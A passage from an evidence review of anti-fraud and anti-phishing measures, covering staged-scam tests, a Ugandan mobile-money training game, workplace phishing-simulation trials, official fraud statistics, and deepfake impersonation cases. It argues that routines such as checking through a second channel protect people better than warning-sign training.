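People who ignore doubtful emails gain nothing from the lesson, because the genuine messages they miss cost more than the extra scams they avoid. People who ring the sender instead save about £14,000. The totals exaggerate real costs, since the emails in the experiment were harder to judge than most of what people receive, but this doesn't affect the difference between the two rows. Extra suspicion does little harm if it leads to an easy check. None of the tests in Kenya, Nigeria or the United States measured whether it does, because participants could only label a message real or fake, or rate an offer.

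### Staged scams

Judging messages in a survey is also easier than refusing a fraudster, so a few researchers have given people advice and later staged a scam to see what they would do. *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), by the Scams Against Older Adults Advisory Group, which the US Federal Trade Commission set up, describes several of these tests.

In one trial, people received a leaflet about fraudsters who pose as technical support staff. Two weeks later, they were no better than others at resisting a staged scam of this kind. A 2003 AARP study compared ways of preparing people for fraudulent telephone sales. Some had to imagine, whenever they answered the phone, that a person in a black ski mask was at the door asking for money. This did not stop them from responding to a later fraudulent offer. People who made their own plan for getting off the phone were less likely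 to respond. In a more recent field test, people who had learned about scammers' tactics and the value of delaying a decision were much less likely to engage with a fraudulent offer, though according to the review, it is unclear whether the advice to delay contributed.

Warnings can also help past fraud victims. Burke and colleagues describe an experiment by Scheibe and others (2014), who telephoned victims and warned them about particular scams. Two to four weeks later, these people were better at resisting a telemarketing scheme, especially if they had been warned about that scheme. Like the forewarning in an inoculation, such a call gives people something close to a base rate. But past victims may be unusually receptive to warnings, and telephoning people one at a time is expensive.

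Someone who refused every caller would also refuse a staged scam, so these tests can't distinguish people who recognise scams from people who are suspicious of everyone. They still show how people behave under pressure better than surveys do. The review cites research suggesting that people in a heightened emotional state struggle to remember earlier warnings during a scam. This is a serious problem for a defence that relies on judging how plausible a request is, since fraudsters often begin by frightening or exciting their victims.

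Fraudsters can also coach victims to ignore warnings. People who had paid scammers with gift cards told researchers that they had seen warning signs in the shops, but the scammers had told them to ignore the signs. The review recommends stating what is true, such as that the government will never tell anyone to buy gift cards, which is also a statement about channel plausibility. It advises against repeating the scammers' claims, because some older people may later remember them as true.

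### A routine rehearsed by phone

*Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud* (Bird and Mazer, 2026) reports a trial in Uganda with 27,162 mobile money users, many times more than any other trial described here. Half of them could play *Beera Mubangule* ("Be Ready"), a free audio game that works on any basic phone and requires no reading. It follows a couple with a small business who receive a call asking for a PIN, a call from someone pretending to work for their mobile money provider, and news of a prize. Players press keys under time pressure to decide what the couple should do, then hear what happens.

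The game teaches a three-step routine: stop, check and act. The user first breaks off contact with the caller, then consults a person or source they trust, and finally refuses or reports the request. In *How Interactive Storytelling is Protecting Ugandans from Mobile Money Fraud*, Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a research non-profit that helped to run the trial, compares the routine to crossing a street. The design came from interviews with victims, who described how fraudsters create urgency, discourage reflection and stop people from consulting anyone.

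About 73% of the people with access to the game finished it, taking 18 minutes on average. They earned 1,000 Ugandan shillings ($0.27) for each of the game's two levels. IPA reports the following results from a later survey, in which people described their own experiences.

| Outcome | Without the game | With the game |
|---|---|---|
| Lost money to fraud in the previous six months | 7.1% | 5.7% |
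| The same, women only | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Shared their phone, SIM or PIN information | 19.7% | 17.6% |
| Checked for unknown SIM cards registered in their name | 21.2% | 24.9% |
| Reported fraud attempts in the previous six months | 23.2% | 35.6% |
| Saved through mobile money | 37% | 39.9% |

This is the strongest evidence so far that training can protect the public, because the researchers measured real losses six to nine months after the game. The absolute effect is modest, with about 14 fewer people per 1,000 losing money to fraud in half a year.

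Bird and Mazer write that trained users were losing 20% less money. The share of people who lost money fell from 7.1% to 5.7%, which is also a 20% drop, so they probably mean that 20% fewer people lost any money. The two claims are equivalent only if the average victim lost the same amount in both groups. The figures are also self-reported. Training could make victims more embarrassed to admit a loss, which would exaggerate the benefit, or help them recognise a past payment as fraud, which would hide some of the benefit.

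Complaint records from Uganda's communications regulator don't depend on people's memories, but the published figures are inconsistent. Bird and Mazer say that trained users filed 67% more fraud complaints, but they also give the rise as 0.36 percentage points from a base of 0.7%, which is an increase of about 51%. Rounding can't explain the difference. The two figures may use different comparison groups, because some untrained people received text messages about fraud and seem to have complained less often than those who received none. By the percentage-point figure, fewer than four extra people in every 1,000 complained. In the conference abstract *Building critical capabilities against digital deception*, Bird and Mazer interpret the rise as people speaking up more rather than suffering more fraud, and the fall in losses found by the survey supports this interpretation.

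### Practice or information

Bird and Mazer attribute the results to practice rather than warnings, citing the effects of text message reminders. These led trained people to complain more, but hardly changed the knowledge, attitudes and practices of people who had not played the game. This comparison is imperfect because the two groups received different texts. According to IPA's *Can Interactive Mobile Phone Games Help Consumers Detect and Prevent Fraud*, everyone in the trained group received seven texts, which summarised the lessons and encouraged specific actions. Some people in the untrained group received only two, about checking SIM registrations and making complaints.

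Two texts are a weak substitute for an 18-minute story. To show that practice made the difference, the researchers would have needed another group who heard the same story without making choices. They also can't separate the game's effect from that of the seven reminders, because everyone who played the game received them. Robb and Wendel's experiment supports the case for practice, because some participants read advice about impersonation scams and did not improve. But their experiment had people practise telling real emails from fake ones, whereas the Ugandan game had them practise deciding what to do next.

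The game may also have succeeded because someone following the routine does not have to estimate how likely a call is to be genuine. They only have to notice that the caller is rushing them or asking for a PIN or money, and that can prompt them to stop. In Levine's terms, the request becomes the trigger for suspicion when fluent wording provides none.

The "check" step uses a second channel, like ringing the builder about a new account number, so it works even when the story is plausible. The routine helps less against a one-sided argument, such as the supplement company's.

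Such training could be cheap. Bird and Mazer estimate that offering the game to Uganda's 11.4 million reachable mobile money users would prevent losses of $3.5 million to $4.5 million a year. It would cost about $30,000 a year if phone companies waived their charges, and about $789,000 at commercial rates. These estimates assume the same completion rate as in the trial, where players were paid.

The published accounts describe no test of whether players could recognise a genuine call or message. Bird and Mazer point out that trained users saved and borrowed more through mobile money and were more likely to say that the service felt safe, so the game evidently did not frighten them away from it. But they may still have hung up on real calls from their provider. Hanging up on a real call matters less for someone who follows the routine than for someone who has only learned to be suspicious,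 because the routine's next step is to contact the provider and check.

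## Trials of phishing training at work

An employer can send its staff a fake phishing email and record who clicks, whereas the researchers in Uganda had to ask people whether they had lost money. Many employers already run such exercises, partly to satisfy regulators and insurers, and a few have let researchers turn them into experiments.

### What a click measures

In a typical exercise, the security team picks an email from a training firm's library, such as a notice about a suspended account, and sets the company's filters to let it through. Staff receive it among their normal mail, without warning. Anyone who clicks the link lands on a web page where they learn that they failed a test and how they could have spotted the email. This is embedded training, which Kumaraguru and colleagues proposed in 2007 on the theory that people learn best right after making a mistake.

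Unlike a laboratory test, the exercise does not put people on guard by asking them whether an email is genuine.

Clicks are still hard to interpret, because some people open a link to inspect the website before they decide whether to trust it. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, therefore also counted dangerous actions, such as entering a password, and found that at most 73% of clicks led to one. Employees may also avoid clicking without spotting the fake, and one who ignored all email would have a perfect record. At the university that Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, the software recorded staff opening only 35% of the simulated emails for which it tracked opening, although email settings can interfere with such tracking.

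Comparing staff who have seen the training page with staff who haven't is also misleading, because only people who click see the page. Hydari and colleagues analysed 17 campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees. People who had clicked on one simulated email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who had not. Most of this gap probably existed before anyone saw a training page, since some people's jobs or habits make them click more. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers estimated that clicking and then seeing the page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

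To measure the effect of the page itself, researchers have to decide at random, in advance, who will see one if they click.

### The first large warning

A trial by Caputo and colleagues (2014) found no significant benefit from embedded training, which employees see when they fall for a simulated phishing email. Lain and colleagues ran a bigger trial with 14,733 employees of a large company whose business ranges from logistics to finance. Between July 2019 and October 2020, each participant received eight simulated phishing emails, and half of the participants saw a training page whenever they fell for one. A specialist firm helped design the page, which included a video and quizzes, but employees did not have to read it.

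The half with training clicked more often (3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half) and took more dangerous actions (2,730, compared with 2,155). Each half received about 59,000 emails, so the rate of dangerous actions was about 4.6% with training and 3.7% without.

The researchers later sent a questionnaire to 1,000 participants, and 151 completed it. Of those who remembered the training page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. They may have thought the page had blocked a real attack, but with so few replies this is only a plausible explanation.

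A short banner above the email, warning that it looked suspicious, worked much better. A third of participants saw no banner and clicked 3,964 times, while another third saw the short banner and clicked 1,427 times. But the company put these banners only on its simulated phishing emails, so a banner always meant a fake. A real filter would also flag some genuine emails, so staff would have less reason to heed its warnings.

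In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues at ETH Zurich tried to find out which part of training matters. They sent three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland. Some participants who entered their details saw a training page at once, and some received a link to it the next morning. Others received only an email, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. A control group got no follow-up. The table covers people who failed at least one test.

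| What happened after a failure | People | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email, no training page | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The training page helped this time, but mainly because ten people in the control group failed all three tests, compared with one in the training group. The warning email, which taught nothing about spotting phishing, did at least as well. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder rather than the lesson. Neither sending the training a day later nor promising a box of chocolates to people who reported phishing made a clear difference. Compulsory training for people who had failed twice brought no significant improvement.

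If the improvement comes from reminders, it may be mostly increased suspicion. An employee who has just received a warning copied to their manager has good reason to be wary of every email, including genuine ones.

### Eight months at UC San Diego Health

The fullest test took place at a Californian hospital system with more than 19,500 participating employees. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, report that each employee received eight simulated emails, one a month, between January and October 2023. The hospital used ten different emails and varied their order. It also assigned employees at random to five groups of about 3,950, which differed in what they saw after clicking:

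- The control group saw an error message that did not mention phishing.
- Two groups saw a standard training page, either a list of tips or an interactive set of questions.
- Two groups saw a version of one of these pages built around the email they had just clicked on.

The researchers counted any click as a failure, after removing clicks that appeared to come from Microsoft's security software. No training format did best on every email, so the table gives a simple average of the four trained groups. The differences are calculated from the unrounded figures.

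| Story in the email | Control group clicked | Trained groups clicked | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New vacation and sick-leave policy | 31.0% | 30.8% | 0.3 |
| New dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% | 2.9 |
| Speeding ticket to pay | 20.4% | 18.3% | 2.1 |
| New evacuation plan to sign | 11.7% | 8.6% | 3.0 |
| Financial document to review | 11.1% | 10.0% | 1.1 |
| Medical file from a doctor | 9.9% | 9.1% | 0.8 |
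| Shared document | 9.6% | 6.8% | 2.8 |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% | 2.2 |
| Password stolen by hackers | 3.4% | 1.1% | 2.3 |
| Outlook account suspended | 1.6% | 1.9% | −0.3 |
| Average | 13.8% | 12.0% | 1.7 |

Training reduced clicking, and the trial was large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The odds of failing a given test were 9.5% lower for trained employees than for the control group. But the choice of email mattered far more. Replacing the benefits email with the vacation email raised the control group's click rate by 22 percentage points, about 13 times the reduction from training.

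Employees who avoided one simulated phishing email could still fall for a later one. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, and 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth. Hundreds of people who had avoided the first seven emails fell for the last one.

Most people barely looked at the training. Depending on the format, between 37% and 51% of visits to the training page lasted no measurable time, and the median visit lasted between zero and ten seconds. People reached the end in 24% of visits.

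People who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing later than people who saw one and left early. This may be because careful people are more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people who finished a page of tips did no better than those who abandoned it. People had 18.5% higher odds of failing for each additional page of tips they completed, but only those who keep failing can complete several.

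The hospital also required everyone to take an annual security course. If the course protected people for only a few months, those who had taken it recently should have clicked less than those who had taken it almost a year earlier. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between the time since the course and the chance of failing. Because there was no untrained group for comparison, this result doesn't rule out a small, lasting benefit shared by everyone.

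### Compulsory lessons at a financial technology firm

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a trial that 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm completed. The training was compulsory and came before the test, so people leaving the training page early cannot explain the results. One group of 6,023 employees watched lectures and took a quiz, a second group of 6,026 did the same and then practised on sample phishing emails, and the remaining 462 had no training until the trial was over. After the first two groups had finished training, everyone received one simulated phishing email, which the researchers had graded with the Phish Scale.

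| | Control group | Trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the link | 9.8% | 10.5% |
| Reported the email | 8.9% | 9.7% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The difficulty of the email mattered much more, with click rates of 7.0% for easy emails, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones.

The trial is weaker evidence than its size suggests. To comply with regulations, the firm had to train nearly all its staff, so the control group was small. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the difference in click rates is nearly 3 points either way, so the trial could not have detected a benefit as small as the hospital's 1.7 points.

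Rozema and Davis's data also contain a hint that training helped with the hardest emails, where its effect was 9 to 10 points more favourable than on easy ones. They describe the overall pattern as not significant, though its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the firm spread the emails evenly, only about 170 untrained people would have received a hard one, so the hint needs testing elsewhere.

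Early results from the same project show why small numbers should be treated with caution. *Does Phishing Training Work?*, a poster based on about 4,000 of the firm's employees, concluded that training had an impact and that the interactive version raised reporting by 37%. In the full trial, employees given the interactive version reported 9.9% of the emails, compared with 8.9% for the control group, an 11% increase that could be due to chance.

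### Falling click rates without a control group

Training firms report much better results. According to KnowBe4's *Analyzing Training Effectiveness* (2025), 33.1% of employees clicked on a simulated email before training, 19.8% after 90 days, and 4.1% after a year. KnowBe4 also supplied the annual course at UC San Diego Health.

Such figures can mislead because they compare responses to different tests. In the hospital's control group, 31.0% of people clicked on the vacation email and 1.6% on the Outlook email. An employer that sent the first in January and the second in December would see clicking fall by 95%, more than the 88% in KnowBe4's figures, without having taught its staff anything. This can happen even if a training firm doesn't choose easier emails on purpose. Staff may also learn to recognise the firm's style of test, and the employers still paying after a year may be those with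 good results.

A control group receives the same emails in the same months, so a change in the emails affects both groups equally.

In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 organisations for a year and found that successful attacks halved within six months of regular simulations and training. This is also a fall over time. Hillman and colleagues (2023) sent three simulated emails at an Israeli institution with about 5,000 employees. Clicking fell, but neither the timing nor the content of the training made a significant difference. Ho and colleagues point out that, without a true control group, the trial could not show whether clicking fell merely because the later emails were less convincing.

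The best evidence for a different kind of lesson is an experiment by Jensen and colleagues (2017) with 355 students and staff at an American university. They compared the usual rules for spotting phishing with a "mindfulness" course, which taught people to pause and consider the context of a request. Robinson's *Reducing Employee Phishing Risk with Mindfulness Training* describes the routine as stop, think and check, where checking usually means a phone call. About 24% of untrained people fell for a later simulated attack, compared with 11.8% of those who had learned the rules and 7.5% of those who had also taken the mindfulness course.

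This gain is far larger than the hospital's, and the routine resembles the one in the Ugandan game. But if the three groups were equal in size, the mindfulness course's advantage over the rules was about five people. The attack came only ten days after the training, and the participants had taken a course instead of closing a web page. The experiment suggests how much training can help people who pay attention to it.

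*Learning Not to Take the Bait* reports a similar experiment with 453 undergraduates that also tested them on genuine emails. Mindfulness training improved their ability to tell genuine emails from phishing more than rule-based training did, and it also made them more cautious.

### Stories that staff had no reason to doubt

None of the four training formats at UC San Diego Health taught people to ask how likely a message was to be genuine. The pages built around the actual email covered unusual senders, links and attachments, urgent or threatening language, impersonal greetings, and spelling or grammar mistakes. The standard page of tips was similar but also advised people to use a reputable source to verify a link, which amounts to a second-channel check. However, half of the visits to that page lasted seven seconds or less.

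A chatbot can remove most of these signs, leaving only the sender's address and the link.

The two emails that fooled the largest number of trained staff were about leave and dress codes. These subjects concern every employee, and human resources departments do write about them, so asking whether such news was likely would not have helped much. The two password emails fooled the fewest, perhaps because staff already knew that most messages of that kind are fake. If so, they were using a base rate for such messages, which they had not learned from the trial's training pages.

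To doubt the vacation email, staff would have needed to know how their employer announces a new policy. The hospital could make this easy to know by posting policies only on its staff website and never emailing links to them. Any such link would then be strong evidence of a fake. Banks face the same choice about links in their texts, but an employer can also require every department to follow the rule.

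In a related finding, Hydari and colleagues reported that training pages annotating an email's warning signs were associated with slightly more repeat clicking, while pages urging people to report suspicious emails largely removed the effect of one click on the next. However, each page accompanied a different email, so with only 17 campaigns it is hard to separate the page's effect from the email's.

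### Genuine emails

None of the large workplace trials measured whether training made staff reject genuine emails. The hospital trial did not examine reports, and the fintech trial counted only reports of simulated phishing. In the first ETH Zurich trial, which came closest, employees reported 7,191 emails from outside the exercise over 15 months. Of these, 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters.

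About half of these reports were therefore false alarms, but the false-alarm rate was well below 50%, because it is the share of all genuine emails that people reported. The company had given the reporting button to about 21,000 people, who made roughly one false report for every six employees in 15 months. The researchers did not publish separate counts for trained and untrained staff, and they could not count the genuine emails that people deleted without reporting. In a hospital, those deletions would do more harm than mistaken reports.

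Reporting is an easy second-channel check, because an employee who is unsure can press a button and leave the decision to someone with better information. At the ETH Zurich team's partner company, software handled most of the 7,191 reports, and staff had to judge only 689. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a fraudster targeted 100 employees, the company would receive between 8 and 25 reports, probably including one within five minutes. The security team could then remove the email from everyone else's inbox. At the fintech firm, the first report came before the first click for 9 of the 17 emails that received both.

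In *Beyond the Click* (2026), by Dawkins and Haney of NIST, three experts from universities and industry discuss why many phishing training programmes fail to change behaviour, the need for meaningful measures of success, and how whole organisations can become more resilient. Click rates alone are a poor measure, since they fall both when staff learn to recognise fakes and when they stop reading email. An employer could learn more by also recording how many trained and untrained staff act on a genuine notice, such as one for annual benefits enrolment.

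### Why a two-point gain matters little

An organisation receives many phishing emails, and an attacker may need only one to succeed. Suppose that 14% of untrained employees and 12% of trained ones click on a phishing email, roughly the averages at UC San Diego Health, and that each email reaches a different person. If p is the chance of a click on one email, the chance of at least one click on n emails is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

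| Phishing emails that reach an inbox | Chance of at least one click, untrained staff | Chance of at least one click, trained staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 12% |
| 10 | 78% | 72% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Most clicks do not lead to a break-in, because other defences stop the attack. Suppose one click in 100 does, and 1,000 phishing emails reach inboxes in a year. The chance of at least one break-in is then about 75% with untrained staff and 70% with trained staff. Halving the share of clicks that lead to a break-in, without training staff, would lower the chance to 50%.

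In this example, the training reduces the expected number of break-ins from 1.4 to 1.2 a year. If each break-in cost £100,000, that would save £20,000 a year, which may or may not cover the fees and the staff's time. An attacker could easily cancel this saving by switching to a more convincing story, which could raise the click rate by far more than two percentage points.

Ho and colleagues suggest that technical measures may be a better use of limited money. One is a password manager that fills in a password only on the correct website. It would leave the login box on a fake staff website empty even if an employee believed the story about the new vacation policy, but it would not stop an accounts clerk from paying a convincing fake invoice.

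## Fraud records, victim surveys and reported cases

When an accounts clerk pays a fake invoice, the payment may end up in official fraud statistics. These statistics, surveys of people whom fraudsters have approached, and press reports of particular cases show what happens when real money is at stake. They have no control group, so they are weaker evidence of what protects people than a trial would be.

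### What the official figures count

Americans filed 3 million fraud reports with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2025 and reported losses of $15.9 billion, according to Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026). Nearly a third of the reports concerned imposter scams, in which fraudsters pose as a business, a government agency or someone else the victim trusts. Reported losses to these scams were $3.5 billion. The FBI's separate complaints centre for internet crime received 1,008,597 complaints and recorded losses of nearly $21 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The two totals can't be added because the FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies.

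UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, counts payments that fraudsters trick customers into making. Its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) gives 248,070 cases in 2025, with losses of £576.4 million. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) instead interviews a sample of households in England and Wales about crimes they have experienced, whether or not they reported them. It estimates 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026, 11% more than a year earlier.

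Someone who gets a text that appears to be from their bank needs the base rate, which is the share of such texts that are fake. None of these figures provides it, because none of these bodies also counts the genuine texts.

Fraud records also miss most fraud attempts. The Office for National Statistics estimated 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025, while Action Fraud, then the public reporting service, recorded 299,046, or about 7% of that estimate. *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare*, a 2026 review by Hanoch and colleagues, cites evidence that close to 90% of victims tell no agency, including their bank. UK Finance counts only cases in which someone lost money, so it leaves out scam texts that fooled nobody.

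The same number of fraud reports can fit very different amounts of fraud, depending on what share of recipients report it. Suppose, as an invented example, that banks send 100 million genuine alerts a year and a regulator receives a million reports of fake ones. If one recipient in 20 reports a fake, there were 20 million fakes, and 83% of all alerts were genuine. If only one in 500 does, there were 500 million fakes, and 17% of all alerts were genuine.

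The ONS also asked victims how the fraudster had first reached them. In 79% of frauds there had been no contact, so the victim had no message to judge. Where there was contact, 39% of cases began with a phone call, 32% online, 13% by email and 4% by text. These are shares of frauds, so they do not show how likely each type of message is to be fake. Nearly every text about an unpaid parcel fee could be fake, and texts would still account for few frauds if most people ignored them.

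The mix of scams can also change quickly. Reports of government imposters rose 40% in 2025, partly because of fake messages about road tolls, according to an FTC alert that Hays Post (2026) reprinted. According to the FTC, 38% of people who reported a fraud in 2024 had lost money, up from 27% in 2023, although the number of reports was stable. Fraudsters may have become more successful, or people who had lost nothing may have become less likely to report.

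Official figures are more useful for deciding which requests people should learn to refuse. The FTC found that some of the costliest imposter scams start with a fake security alert and end with the victim moving money to "protect" it. In June 2026 the FTC and its partners ran a campaign called Never Ever, about things that government agencies and businesses will never do. People can use this advice about channel plausibility without knowing how many texts are fake. Next year's complaints may not show whether the campaign worked, since people who learn about fraud may report more of it, as the players of the Ugandan game did.

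### Counting the frauds that used AI

The FBI's 2025 figures were the first to count complaints that mentioned AI separately. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* reports 22,364 such complaints, about 2% of the total, with losses of $893 million. The FBI accepts that this could be too low. Victims lost $8.6 billion to investment scams, of which the FBI could tie $632 million to AI, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

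The count of AI fraud cases depends on victims realising that a voice, photograph or email came from a machine. Better imitations will therefore be missed more often, so a fall in the count could mean that AI fraud has become rarer or harder to notice.

### What people say stopped them

Surveys can reach people who were approached but lost nothing. In 2019, the FINRA Foundation, the Better Business Bureau's research institute and Stanford University's Center on Longevity published a survey of 1,408 people in the United States and Canada who had reported a scam to the bureau. Of these, 47% had not engaged with the fraudster, 30% had engaged but lost no money, and 23% had lost money. People who escaped gave reasons such as having heard of the scam, finding something odd about the request, or being warned by someone else.

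Hearing about a scam beforehand seems especially useful. Hanoch and colleagues cite a later analysis of people who had reported fraud, in which those who already knew about the scam were 80% less likely to respond to it. This is the best survey evidence that prior plausibility protects people, but the difference may arise because cautious people read more about scams. In a Danish experiment, sending bank customers a warning had no effect on how many later became victims.

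The 2019 survey also left out victims who still believed the fraudster, since everyone in it had already worked out that they were dealing with a scam. Respondents gave their reasons afterwards, so someone who hung up because dinner was ready may later remember hanging up because the caller sounded wrong.

The review describes a field study that did not rely on people's memory. In 2023 Yu and colleagues contacted 644 older Americans and told them about a made-up breach in their accounts at a government agency. About 16% gave the personal information requested, and another 15% engaged but did not give it. Those who had not answered the call had the highest awareness of scams. Their awareness may have protected them, but people who don't pick up will also miss calls about real breaches. The ONS found that 76% of people delete suspicious emails without opening them, but nobody knows how many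 of those emails were genuine.

Other people can notice what a victim misses. Hanoch and colleagues describe Daniel, a dentist, who was driving when a caller claiming to be from the local police said he would be arrested for missing jury duty. Daniel had ignored a jury summons, so the story fitted what he knew, but it was odd that the caller wanted payment in Apple gift cards. He bought $400 worth and was queuing to buy more when a shop assistant told him it might be a scam. The assistant was not afraid of being arrested and could concentrate on the strangest part of the request, the gift cards.

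Under a British scheme called the Banking Protocol, bank branch staff learn the signs that a fraudster may be directing a customer, and alert the police when they see them. UK Finance credits the scheme with 12,034 emergency calls and £58.8 million in prevented losses in 2025, but does not say how many of the calls concerned genuine payments.

### Cloned voices and faked faces

The best-known loss to faked video happened at the British engineering firm Arup. In January 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message, supposedly from the firm's British finance chief, about a secret transaction. Hong Kong police said the employee suspected phishing at first. A video call then seemed to confirm the request, but the finance chief and several colleagues who appeared on it were all fakes. The employee made 15 transfers, worth about HK$200 million ($25 million), and discovered the fraud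 only after contacting head office.

The employee was right to doubt the request before the call. Finance chiefs seldom ask junior staff to move large sums in secret, and seeing familiar faces on a call did not make such requests any more common. The fraudsters had arranged the video call, so it was not the independent second-channel check it seemed to be. The employee eventually rang head office on a known number, and doing so earlier would have stopped the first transfer.

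Six months later someone tried a similar approach on Ferrari. Bloomberg reported that an executive received WhatsApp messages about a confidential acquisition from an unfamiliar number, sent by someone posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. A caller then convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent. The executive grew suspicious and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

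The executive stayed on the fraudster's channel, so this was not a second-channel check. The question worked because the real Vigna could easily answer it and a stranger could not, whereas a stranger can now copy a familiar voice. Ringing back on a known number would have been safer, because a fraudster who had read Vigna's messages might have known the title.

In February 2025 fraudsters imitated the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, in calls to some of the country's richest people. They asked for money to free kidnapped Italian journalists and promised that the Bank of Italy would repay it. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million, which the police later traced and froze. Governments don't normally ask private citizens to advance a ransom, but Iran had released an Italian journalist weeks earlier, which made the story easier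 to believe. Crosetto learned of the fraud when people who had received calls checked with him, but Moratti had already sent the money.

The following month the finance director of a multinational company in Singapore joined a Zoom call with faked versions of the company's senior executives, then transferred about $499,000. According to the Singapore police, the director became suspicious only when the fraudsters asked for another $1.4 million. The bank and the police recovered the money. Apart from its size, the second request was no stranger than the first, and nobody seems to have checked with an outside source between the two.

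The Arup and Ferrari stories both included a reason for secrecy, which explained why the request was unusual and discouraged the target from asking anyone else. Hanoch and colleagues describe the same tactic in an ordinary phone scam. Callers posing as government officials told Charlotte Cowles, a journalist who sometimes writes about finance, that her savings would be safe only if she spoke to no one, and she handed over $50,000 in cash. Honest employers sometimes need confidentiality, but they have little reason to object if an employee confirms a payment with the person who supposedly ordered it.

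These cases can't show how often such calls succeed, and they are better evidence of how a fraud can work than of what usually stops one. Companies have little reason to announce fake calls they ignored, and good reason to keep quiet about losing money. The public learned that Arup was the victim only in May 2024, months after the police had described the case. Journalists also prefer attempts that involve famous names or a clever escape.

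### Scams that build their own plausibility

Calling a known number works when a fraudster impersonates somebody real, but it helps less when the fraudster has invented a person or an investment, because there may be no genuine party to call. UK Finance's figures for 2025 show a similar difference, with losses to impersonation, fake-boss and diverted-invoice scams falling to record lows while losses to purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs.

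| Type of scam in 2025 | Cases | Payments per case | Average loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (goods that never arrive) | 175,809 | 1.5 | £671 |
| Investment | 14,893 | 3.8 | about £14,900 |
| Romance | 6,335 | 9.7 | about £6,200 |

UK Finance attributes the record lows to the industry's spending on fraud prevention and to customer education, but its figures can't separate the effects of the two. The United States also has campaigns about imposters, but reported losses to imposter scams there rose by nearly 20% in the same year.

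Romance fraudsters build trust, sometimes "over months and even years", according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. Then they claim to face a crisis, such as a medical bill or a visa problem, and ask for a small sum, followed by larger ones. In a newer version that combines romance with cryptocurrency, the victim invests through an app that the fraudsters control and sees large but imaginary profits. Hanoch and colleagues describe an investment manager who began with a small amount, made a profit and was able to withdraw money, but eventually lost £300,000.

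The manager had tested the scheme by withdrawing money, but a fraudster who hopes to steal £300,000 can afford to pay out a small sum, so a successful withdrawal has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Months of affectionate messages are equally poor evidence if the fraudster sends them to everyone. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1% chance that a stranger who contacts her online is honest, and she doubles the odds after each week of friendly conversation. After ten weeks she will think he is 91% likely to be honest. If fraudsters are just as friendly as honest strangers, she should still think the chance is 1%.

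Once victims trust the fraudster, they may reinterpret evidence that should make them doubt. Discover's *Scammers use modern tech and psychology to manipulate their victims* describes research on people who kept justifying the relationship after noticing inconsistencies. Some fraudsters supported their stories with forged official letters. In another of Hanoch and colleagues' cases, an 82-year-old retired engineer sent more than $900,000 in ten weeks to a woman he had never met. His bank's president and an FBI agent told him it was a scam, but he did not believe them. A second-channel check could not help by then because he trusted the woman more than the people who were checking.

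The base rate is therefore most useful before trust develops. Someone could decide at the start never to send money to a person they know only online, or invest on that person's advice. This would occasionally mean refusing an honest friend, but they could meet the friend in person first.

### Who falls victim

Hanoch and colleagues find little support for the common picture of fraud victims as old, poorly educated and bad with money. In surveys and complaint records, older adults generally report fewer frauds than younger and middle-aged people, but lose more each time. Among people who complained to the FTC in 2024, the median loss was $1,450 for those aged 80 and over, compared with $450 to $500 for those aged 20 to 59. But records that investigators seized from mail-fraud operations suggest that victims' odds of responding to another scam rose with age. These records may be more reliable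 on this point, because they don't depend on victims realising what happened or being willing to admit it.

Education does not seem to protect people from fraud, and some studies find that graduates are more likely to be victims. Fraudsters may target graduates because they have more money, or graduates may be too sure they can spot a scam. The ONS found that people with no qualifications were less likely to be victims than people with degrees. But most of the frauds in its survey involved no contact with the fraudster, so the difference may depend more on who uses cards and online accounts than on who is easily fooled.

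Studies of financial knowledge also conflict. Confidence may explain some of the disagreement, since people who know a lot about money may be less careful if they think they can handle a fraudster. In experiments with fake prize letters, some participants planned to ring the number in the letter to find out more, and expected to lose a little time at worst. They were right to want to check, but in a real scam the number would have led to the fraudster.

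Impulsive people and those with little self-control appear to be at greater risk in several studies, though fewer researchers have measured this. Temporary circumstances matter too. Victims of gift-card scams told interviewers the fraudster had reached them when they were busy at work, had just woken up, were short of money or rushing to an appointment.

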